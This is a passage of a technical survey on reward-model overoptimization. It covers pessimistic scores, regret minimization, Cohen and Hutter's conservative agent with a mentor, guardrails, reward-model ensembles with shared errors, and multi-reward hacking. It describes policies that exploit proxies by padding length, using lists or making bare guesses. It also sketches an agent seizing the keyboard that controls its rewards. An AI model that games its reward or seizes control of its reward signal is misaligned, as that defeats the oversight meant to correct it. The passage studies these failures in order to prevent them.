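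The designer also has to choose β. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty that keeps the trained policy near its reference. A weaker penalty then brings more pessimism, which is sensible because a policy with more freedom has more chances to exploit errors. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and could differ. Fixing β this way requires the stated variances to be accurate, whereas a designer who tunes the multiple of the variance by hand can partly compensate for variances that are too small.

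### Why subtract and not add?

The same paper derives an optimistic score, β ln E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. The derivation treats each option as succeeding with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward and then conditioning on success gives the optimistic score. Replacing the adversary with a helper who shifts the distribution upwards under the same penalty gives the same score.

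The three scores move a KL-penalized policy by different amounts. At β = 1, an estimate of 2 would multiply the option's reference probability by 7.39, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, and an estimate of −2 would multiply it by 0.14. For the original ten estimates, the optimistic score uses the arithmetic mean of the ten factors, 5.94, which makes the option much more common. The expected value uses their geometric mean, 3.32, and the pessimistic score uses their harmonic mean, 0.63, which makes the option rarer.

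The mathematics gives no reason to prefer pessimism over optimism. Hahami and colleagues choose pessimism because training against a reward model pushes a policy towards the answers that the model overrates. Optimism makes sense for an agent that can try an uncertain option without losing much and learn from the result.

In theory, pessimism is not clearly better than the alternatives when an agent cannot collect more data. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must pick one option using only a fixed set of past observations. The agent ranks each option by its average result plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that option. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic about options with little data, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For any α within a suitable range, whether negative, zero or positive,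 the worst-case regret (the expected shortfall from the best option) is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method can achieve.

The rules suit different problems. Suppose a visitor chooses from ten restaurants, some with thousands of reviews and the rest with one each. Pessimism works if at least one good restaurant has thousands of reviews. Optimism works if every restaurant worse than some good one has thousands of reviews, a much stronger condition. If three of the ten, chosen at random, have thousands of reviews, Xiao and colleagues' bound on regret is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 119 of 120 cases. Their simulations confirmed that each approach does better on some problems. Optimism did better when the past data consisted mostly of poor options and the good ones were nearly untried.

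This is a fairly strong reason for pessimism when the data come from people who mostly choose reasonable options, but a much weaker one when everyone has been choosing badly.

### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

Pessimism across several reward models is also difficult because of how people train them. Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change how well it fits the data.

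As in inverse reward design, such a constant can determine the worst-case choice unless the designer fixes a reference point. Suppose one reward model scores answer A 4 and answer B 2, and another scores A 1 and B 2. The minimum score is 1 for A and 2 for B, so a pessimistic objective selects B. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores raises A's minimum to 4 and leaves B's at 2, so the objective now selects A. The mean score is higher for A in both cases.

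Minimizing regret removes the constant without needing a reference point. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define regret as the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same reward function. They minimize the largest regret across all plausible reward functions. Adding a constant to a reward function changes both policies' rewards equally, so the gap stays the same.

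Suppose two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and an adversary may change the scores by a total of 0.4. A policy maximizes its worst-case average reward by giving each answer half the time. This guarantees 0.7, compared with 0.6 if it always gives the first answer. The equal split is best whenever the adversary's allowance exceeds the 0.2 gap between the scores, so the policy ignores which answer scored higher. A policy that minimizes worst-case regret instead gives the first answer 75% of the time. Its regret is at most 0.15, compared with 0.3 for the equal split and 0.2 for always giving the first answer.

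Wang and colleagues trained language models with both objectives and scored them with a held-out reward model. The score peaked at 1.43 for a version of the regret method and at 0.79 for worst-case value. The standard algorithms PPO and GRPO peaked at 1.20 and 1.27, so optimizing worst-case value did worse than ordinary training on this benchmark. However, peak scores overstate how well every method would do in practice, because a designer without the held-out model would not know when to stop training.

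### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

So far, the adversary has changed the rewards of single options. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to an agent's model of the whole world. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the agent's past actions and observations. The agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, then selects models in order from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold s. It values each policy by its lowest expected future reward under any selected model, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

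In the following example, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| World-model | Probability | Value of policy A | Value of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Policy A has the higher expected value, 0.79 against 0.55. If s is 85%, the agent keeps the first two models and chooses A, with a worst case of 0.8. If s is 95%, it also keeps the third model, which lowers A's worst case to 0.1, so it chooses B. If s is 99%, it keeps all four, and both policies have a worst case of zero.

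The agent can also defer to a mentor, who may be a human or an existing policy that people trust. At each step, it randomly samples a world-model and a hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, each according to its probability. It then calculates the reward the mentor would collect in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. For example, if the pessimistic value is 0.5, the mentor's estimated value is 0.7, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 10% of the time. It always defers if its own pessimistic value is zero.

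Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent's own policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among the agent's hypotheses about the mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive number. They do not establish how long either result takes.

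Unlike the pessimistic imitator described earlier, the agent pursues reward and does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of s.

### Avoiding what has never happened

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. It covers any event that a program can recognize within the computing limits of the world-models, such as the agent's first deletion of a company's backups. If s is close enough to one, then with high probability the event either never happens or first happens because of an action the mentor chose. Nobody has to define the event for the agent or know in advance what it is.

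The proof uses an altered copy of the true world-model. The copy makes the same predictions until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models fit the past equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. While the copy is among the models the agent keeps, any policy that would cause the event next has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses a different policy, or defers to the mentor if every policy's worst case is zero.

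The remaining risk is that the copy's probability falls so low that the agent drops it. Let w be the copy's probability at the start. The probability of the true model seldom falls far, and the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Since the copy's probability moves in step with it, the chance of failure over the agent's whole lifetime is at most

(1 − s)/w.

Cohen and colleagues' later argument against learned imitators relied on a similar copy, which let an agent do something new with little downside. Here the copy prevents that, because the agent acts on the worst-case model among those it has kept.

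Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent that might seize control of its own rewards. In one world-model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Both models fit ordinary experience. An expected-value maximizer might take over the keyboard, or at least test whether doing so works. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect little reward from a takeover, because under the first model the operators would be unhappy. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen suggests that an agent needs much less pessimism to get this benefit than the theorem requires to make a catastrophe very unlikely.

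All these protections depend on the mentor. The theorem still holds if the mentor deletes the backups. The theorem also covers only the immediate cause of an event. An action that causes a disaster years later counts as an event too, but recognizing it may take more computation than the world-models allow.

### How much pessimism is enough?

The theorem's bound can be hard to meet. Suppose the true world-model starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and describing the event takes 20 extra bits, which makes the copy about a million times less probable than the true model. Then w is about one in a billion. To keep the failure rate to at most 1%, the agent can ignore no more than about one part in 100 billion of its total probability. A long period under the mentor's control can raise the probability of the true model, and with it that of the copy. But even if the true model becomes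 almost certain, the agent can ignore no more than about one part in 100 million.

At that level of caution, the agent takes a vast number of odd hypotheses seriously. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a new kind of disaster will probably also avoid a new kind of success that is equally simple to describe. It can still beat its mentor at familiar tasks, as it does with the coin, but it would be unlikely to take the step that completes the first cure for a disease.

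In his post, Cohen writes that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about moderate levels of pessimism. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that its observations make 99% certain, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

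Armstrong raises a general objection to setting such a parameter by hand, which also applies to quantilizers. An agent with no restraint maximizes U, and one with complete restraint achieves little or nothing, but nobody knows how the results vary between these extremes. For example, no single q works for a quantilizer if V collapses when q falls below 0.1 in one possible world, while in another the agent does nothing useful until q is below 0.05.

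For quantilizers, a bound on the average error partly answers the question, because it determines a q with a known guarantee. The pessimistic agent has a similar-looking formula, (1 − s)/w, but a designer cannot measure w, which is the prior probability of a world-model that nobody can identify, altered by an event that perhaps nobody has thought of. The designer can only argue for a lower limit on w.

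The agent can also be run only with very simple sets of world-models. Cohen suggests approximating it with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the plan turns out badly. He grants that any practical approximation might lose the safety guarantee. If the adversary fails to find the one model that predicts a danger, the agent will act as though the danger did not exist.

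### Pessimism or expected value?

Armstrong claims in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that any good reason for pessimism can be included in the distribution or the utility function. The robust score partly supports this claim. It is equivalent to an expected utility, and a designer who cares more about losses than gains can write that utility function directly. A hard minimum has no comparable justification. In Armstrong's most extreme example, only one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, but optimizing the minimum still protects them all.

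The argument is weaker when the distribution itself is in doubt. An expected-value maximizer that gives an altered world-model a probability of one in a billion will ignore it unless the loss is enormous. To reproduce Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the designer would have to attach a huge loss to every simple unprecedented event, though most are harmless. The distribution and utilities would then no longer represent what anyone believes or wants, and a worst-case rule would describe the policy more accurately. Armstrong allows that using a minimum might be safer in practice, because people who try to write down all their trade-offs may be too clever and get them wrong.

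A designer with well-tested probabilities has little reason to score options below their expected value, unless the designer is averse to losses. As the previous section showed, if an agent has the right prior and error model, the options it chooses turn out, on average, as good as it estimated, so any further discount only makes its choices worse. The case for pessimism is strongest when a search can reach options unlike anything the designer has tested, a mistake could be irreversible, and a decent alternative is available.

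### When every action looks bad

If an agent considers enough hypotheses, at least one will rate every available action as bad. In the table of world-models, the fourth gave both policies a value of zero, so an agent that judged them by that model had no reason to prefer either. Maximizing expected value avoids this problem, because a hypothesis that lowers the value of every option equally does not change their ranking.

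Robust scores do not tie exactly, but they can come close. Suppose one option is worth 2 and another 1, except under a hypothesis with a probability of 1%, where both are worth −10. Their expected values differ by 0.99, but at β = 1 their robust scores differ by only 0.001. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the policy's odds between the two options are almost the same as the reference policy's. The agent therefore does almost no optimizing and follows its reference policy, which is harmless if that policy is safe.

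Another remedy is to score each option by how much better it is than a default, such as doing nothing, under the same hypothesis. If doing nothing is also worth −10 under the gloomy hypothesis, every option scores zero there, and the choice depends on the other hypotheses. Worst-case regret has the same advantage. Neither remedy helps if the agent takes seriously a hypothesis under which any intervention is disastrous and only doing nothing is safe. In that case, the agent will do nothing.

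Cohen and Hutter's agent gets out of this position by deferring to its mentor. When the agent's pessimistic value is zero, the mentor acts, and the agent learns from what follows. If the real reward is positive, as their proof requires, it is evidence against the models that predicted zero, and the agent can eventually drop them. This takes the mentor's time, and the theorem gives no bound on how much the agent will need.

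Another approach gives a hypothesis less weight as it becomes less plausible, instead of giving it full weight until it is dropped. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects an action if its risk of harm is too high. If one of the agent's theories is correct, always relying on the theory that predicts the most harm would be safe but extremely restrictive. The guardrail instead multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, selects the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction.

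Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict a harm with chances of 1%, 10% and 90%. The average risk is 7.7%, so a guardrail that uses the average with an 8% limit would allow the action. The cautious guardrail instead multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm, and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.045, so it uses the third theory's 90% and rejects the action. If later evidence lowers the third theory's probability to 1% and raises the second's to 29%, the second has the largest product, and the estimate falls to 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the selected prediction is at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory had a nonzero probability from the start.

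When a guardrail rejects every candidate action, the system falls back on its default. For a chatbot, that may mean declining to answer, which is usually safe. For an aircraft's autopilot, no default is safe in every situation, and handing over to a pilot helps only if the pilot is ready. One commenter on Cohen's post observed that this kind of agent will not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. In Armstrong's example, an AI unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. The AI should press the button if it cancels a launch, but not if it starts one. No level of pessimism leads to the right choice in both cases. A mentor can choose correctly, but only after finding out in time what the button does.

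## Ensembles of proxies

The pessimistic scores in the previous section require a distribution over an option's possible values. A common way to get one is to train an ensemble, a set of proxies for the same target, and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. The designer then combines the scores into one, often lowering it where the proxies disagree.

Suppose a visitor consults three rating websites, which give restaurant A 4.9, 4.8 and 3.2 stars, and restaurant B 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5. A visitor who reads only the first site chooses A, but B has the higher average (4.4 to 4.3) and the higher minimum (4.3 to 3.2). Comparing the sites helps much less if they all take their reviews from the same source.

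The method therefore assumes that the members' errors are largely independent. Individual errors can be large, but when one member badly overrates an option, the others must rarely overrate it too.

### Early experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in a setting where they could compute the true target. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller proxies on these labels. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pre-trained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

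Coste and colleagues compared the three rules that the previous section derived from a single robust score: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They first tested the rules using best-of-N, with N up to 12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters. All three raised the final true score over a single proxy, by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell as N grew under the mean rule, but not under the other two.

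The eventual decline in the true score was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the decline without noticeably lowering the final score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

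With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards answers that only some members overrated, and the variance rule seems to have helped by limiting this shift.

Ensembles are well suited to random label errors because their members can fit the noise differently. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring answers because they are longer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

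They pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles faithfully.

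On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pre-training chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time. Models with the same pre-training as the selecting model also gave its winners much higher scores than the other models did. Much of the error that selection exploited therefore came from pre-training, and fine-tuning with a new seed did not remove it.

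Eisenstein and colleagues next compared ensembles of five reward models. The table shows the share of Reddit prompts on which a larger reward model scored the best-of-N summary higher than one from the unoptimized policy.

| Proxy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five that differ from pre-training onward | 90% |

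The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and the minimum was generally worse. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the proxy's score rose. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles whose members differed from pre-training onward.

These comparisons may overstate how well every method works, because the larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning lowered quality.

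### Flaws that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found several ways that optimized policies exploited all the ensemble members at once. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of answers were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and in the amount of text they shared with the original post. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

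An ensemble can miss proxy failure when its members extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose five reward models learn from data in which people slightly prefer longer summaries. The models add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each extra 100 characters, so a summary with 1,000 extra characters gains between 9 and 11 points. Taking the minimum score still rewards the extra length with 9 points, and subtracting the variance of 0.5 hardly reduces the mean gain of 10. Readers may have stopped wanting a longer summary long before it reached that length.

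Ensemble members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the classification. Strong optimization can move a policy far from that boundary, into a region where all the members are confidently wrong.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose J judges score the same options. Each judge's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is 1/J² times the sum of J variances, each σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². It therefore equals

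σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. The panel is therefore worth

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.3, ten judges are worth about 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 3.26. However many judges the designer adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.33.

The next step is to work out what selection does with the remaining error. Let v be the variance of the mean error, and suppose its tails are no thicker than those of a normal distribution, in the sense that the average of exp(λx) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Suppose the designer draws K options and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let M be the largest mean error among the K options. Since exp(λM) is at most the sum of all K exponentials, its average is at most K exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

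average of M ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K/v), where it equals √(2v ln K). The chosen option's error cannot exceed M, so its score overstates its true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average. The table gives this bound for σ = 1 and K = 512. The last column gives the number of options a designer could search while keeping the bound at 2.15, its value for one judge and ten options.

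| Panel | v | Bound for K = 512 | Options for a bound of 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Ten judges, ρ = 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.1 | about 500 |
| Endlessly many judges, ρ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.9 | about 2,200 |
| Ten independent judges | 0.10 | 1.1 | 10 billion |

The bound is fairly tight for normal errors. With one judge and 512 equally good options, the actual average overstatement is about 3.04.

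The last column shows how much optimization pressure each panel allows when the bound is held fixed. A fixed bound means that v ln K is fixed, so ln K can grow in proportion to the effective number of judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.3 allow about fifty times as many options as one judge. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would allow only about four times as many options as the ten.

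By the 2ε argument from the first section, the designer loses at most 2√(2v ln K) in true value on average by choosing the wrong option. This bound grows slowly as K, the number of options searched, increases.

Both bounds depend on the errors of the options that the search reaches. Afrin and Shihab extend them to searches that use earlier scores to choose where to look next, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything already found. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition because it repeatedly moves the policy towards whatever the judges have overrated. A correlation measured on ordinary answers may then underestimate the correlation on the answers that training produces.

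Averaging also raises the proportion of the remaining error that the judges share. With one judge and ρ = 0.3, shared error accounts for 30% of the error variance. After averaging ten judges, it accounts for 0.30 of 0.37, or 81%. If the errors are normal, shared error also makes up about 81% of the winner's expected overstatement.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging reduces. Afrin and Shihab define it as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If all judges have the same systematic offsets, its expected value is

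σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error add up to exactly σ², so for judges of a given accuracy, one rises as the other falls. With σ = 1 and ten independent judges, the expected disagreement is 0.9 and the variance of the mean error is 0.1. If the correlation is 0.9, these figures become 0.09 and 0.91, so the panel whose members agree more closely is much less reliable.

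Penalizing disagreement can still help when some options are harder to judge than others, because a wide spread then indicates a less certain mean score. But if the errors are normal with the same variances and correlations for every option, the spread carries no information about the error in the mean, so subtracting it only adds noise to the choice.

No cleverer analysis of the scores can recover the shared error. Write judge j's score for option a as V(a) + X_j(a), where V is the true value and X_j is that judge's error. Now take any function h, add h(a) to the true value, and subtract it from every judge's error:

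(V(a) + h(a)) + (X_j(a) − h(a)) = V(a) + X_j(a).

If every judge makes the same error, comparing their scores will not reveal it. Suppose three critics give a rooftop restaurant 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 stars. The restaurant may deserve about 4.6, or it may deserve 3.6 and each critic added a star for the view. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, and a fourth critic who also likes views would not help distinguish them.

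The designer therefore needs a check from outside the panel, or an assumption about the form of the shared error. But an outside check has errors of its own, which can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose ten judges have independent errors with variance 1, and the designer measures them against a check whose own error has variance 0.5. If the check underrates an answer, all ten judges appear to overrate it. Each judge's apparent error has variance 1.5, and each pair has a covariance of 0.5, so the apparent correlation is one third. The designer would wrongly conclude that the ten judges are worth only 2.5 independent ones.

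Two checks solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The designer measures each judge's errors against both checks and calculates the covariance between the two sets of errors. The checks' own errors then average out. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, this method estimated a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002.

Finding two such checks is much harder outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two language-model judges from different families, both kept out of the panel. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) At least one judge was therefore a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, which have no answer key.

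Disagreement also predicted error poorly in an earlier experiment. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they could measure each ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was at most 0.36. The correlation rose modestly with more members and larger models.

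Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to have labelled. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on a random selection, although the ensembles' probabilities were well calibrated overall. An ensemble's probabilities can reflect how often it errs without identifying the cases where it does, and a pessimistic score requires identifying those cases.

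### Measured panels

Afrin and Shihab also measured real reward models and found that four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In best-of-32 selection, moving from one judge to these four reduced how much the score overstated the selected answer's quality, from 1.19 to 0.80 with one answering model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The choices themselves improved less, with the loss relative to the best available answer falling from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

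The researchers measured these errors against a single held-out judge, so some of the apparent correlation may be that judge's error. A second audit avoided this by using mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and for about 37% of the problems at least one answer was correct. Selecting by the mean score of five judges found a correct answer for 10% of the problems. Selecting by the minimum score and selecting with a variance penalty each reached 10.8%, and the single judge that had done best on other problems reached 7.5%. None of these rules differed reliably from the mean.

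Afrin and Shihab compared panels of five judges with single judges across all possible choices of judge. The panels selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), which is evidence of a modest benefit. However, the answering model got only about 3% of its answers right. The researchers also tried to certify a limit on the search error from 80 pairs of answers. This limit was no better than the one that follows from the range of the scores, and they estimate that a useful one would require around 100,000 pairs.

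Panels of larger models have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct for each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

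All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was correct on 72% of the items, compared with roughly 94% for independent judges that were equally accurate on items of similar difficulty. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

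The best single model matched the panel on this dataset, with 71.8% accuracy, and beat it on another, 84.2% to 77.7%. Kohli picked the best model using the same items, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but not by enough to explain a gap of 6.5 points. A designer who knows which judge is best may do better to rely on it than to let eight weaker judges with similar flaws outvote it.

### Making the members differ

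Adding similar members soon stops helping, so designers can improve an ensemble mainly by changing how its members are made. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles performed poorly because every member started from the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning works with little data because it keeps most of what the pre-trained model has learned, which also leaves the members alike. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, since varying the pre-training seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed.

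Pre-training several models with different seeds is expensive and makes their errors only partly independent. Eisenstein and colleagues' five models still learned from the same kind of text and the same human preferences, and all were biased toward lists and long summaries. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. Among Kohli's nine, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A designer can measure these correlations on a validated region and choose the models whose errors are least correlated, though the correlations may be higher elsewhere.

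Running several reward models for every answer also takes more computation. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several trained networks into one network. WARM (2024) averages separately fine-tuned reward models. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) instead copy certain layers of one model eight times, train the copies as specialists within a larger network, and then merge them into a single set of layers.

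Fu and Xue trained a policy with 1.1 billion parameters against several kinds of reward model and scored it with a larger reward model. The policy's score rose early and then collapsed when it was trained against an ordinary reward model. It reached a higher peak and fell much less with the merged model. The versions that activated four or six specialists at a time during training also generally scored higher than WARM and than four-model ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty.

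The evidence is limited, because the larger reward model learned from the same preference data and could share the merged model's flaws. The best merged version of this size also agreed with human preferences only 58% to 61% of the time on three test sets, where guessing would achieve 50%. Weight averaging has a further drawback for uncertainty-aware optimization, because a merged model gives only one score per answer and so provides no disagreement to measure.

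### One trusted reward among several

Developers also combine rewards that measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is short. Averaging these rewards does not cancel their errors, because they do not estimate the same quantity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging them can direct training towards whichever reward is easiest to earn.

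Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems with two rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts at a new problem was correct.

| Reward used in training | At least one of four correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
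| Average of the two | 22% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58% | 175 |

When the two rewards were averaged, the model learned to write a bare guess. A guess always earns the brevity reward, while a serious attempt only sometimes earns the correctness reward. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training always ends at the easier behaviour if the rule treats both rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. Taking the minimum gives no credit for a short wrong answer, but also none for a long correct one. The model probably settled on guessing because guesses were right often enough to earn something.

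Reducing the weight on brevity does not reliably reduce its effect, because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and rescales their rewards to a common spread. Suppose four of eight answers to a hard problem are short and none is correct. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers receive a reward of 0.1 and the others receive 0. GRPO rescales these rewards to +1 and −1, and it would do the same if the weight were 0.5. On problems that the model cannot yet solve, brevity therefore has its full effect at any positive weight.

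Li and colleagues' remedy is to choose one reward as an anchor and let the others count only when an answer satisfies it. With one additional reward, the combined score is

R_anchor × (1 + λR_other)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is, a long correct answer scores 0.5, and a short correct answer scores 1. In the experiment, answers were 44% shorter than under training for correctness alone, and the success rate was about five percentage points lower. The method also prevented the collapse in tests on programming problems and on other models with up to 30 billion parameters.

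To choose the anchor, the researchers briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone. They measure how far each copy moves from the original, in KL divergence per token, and select the reward that causes the smallest movement. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. The divergence was 2.8 to 23 times as large for the other rewards as for correctness, so the rule selected correctness in every test.

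Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward can change a model only slightly and still disagree with the true target. For example, a reward for flattery might hardly change a model that already flatters its users. The anchor in these experiments was an exact check against known answers or software tests. A learned judge in its place would pass on all its errors, because every other reward counts only when an output passes the anchor's check.

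## Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Comparing judges cannot reveal an error they all make, so some methods instead lower the scores of options that look unlike those on which the proxy is known to be reliable. Suppose a website's ratings have matched a visitor's own opinion of ordinary bistros. A rating of 4.9 is then good evidence that the visitor will like another bistro, but weak evidence about a restaurant where guests eat in total darkness.

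The adjusted score is U(a) − λ × novelty(a), where λ sets the size of the penalty. This method needs only one reward model, but it assumes that the proxy's large errors occur on unusual options and that the novelty measure gives those options high scores.

### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply this idea to best-of-N. A reward model is a neural network that turns an answer into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it computes a score. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers from the reward model's tenth layer. The predictor trains only on answers that the language model typically writes, so it should do well on similar answers and badly on unusual ones. The novelty score is the squared distance between the predictor's numbers and the real ones.

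Training the predictor requires sample questions but no human judgements, and computing the novelty score takes about as much computation as computing the reward. An older technique called curiosity encourages an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations where such a predictor fails. Yu and colleagues instead subtract the prediction error from the reward, and call their method caution.

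In their experiments, they rescale both scores to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and vary the relative weight w of the novelty score. One way to combine them is

(1 − w) × reward − w × novelty.

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and a novelty of 1.5, and answer B has a reward of 0.5 and a novelty of −0.5. A scores higher when w = 0.2 (1.3 to 0.5), but B scores higher when w = 0.8 (0.5 to −0.8).

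### Results on three benchmarks

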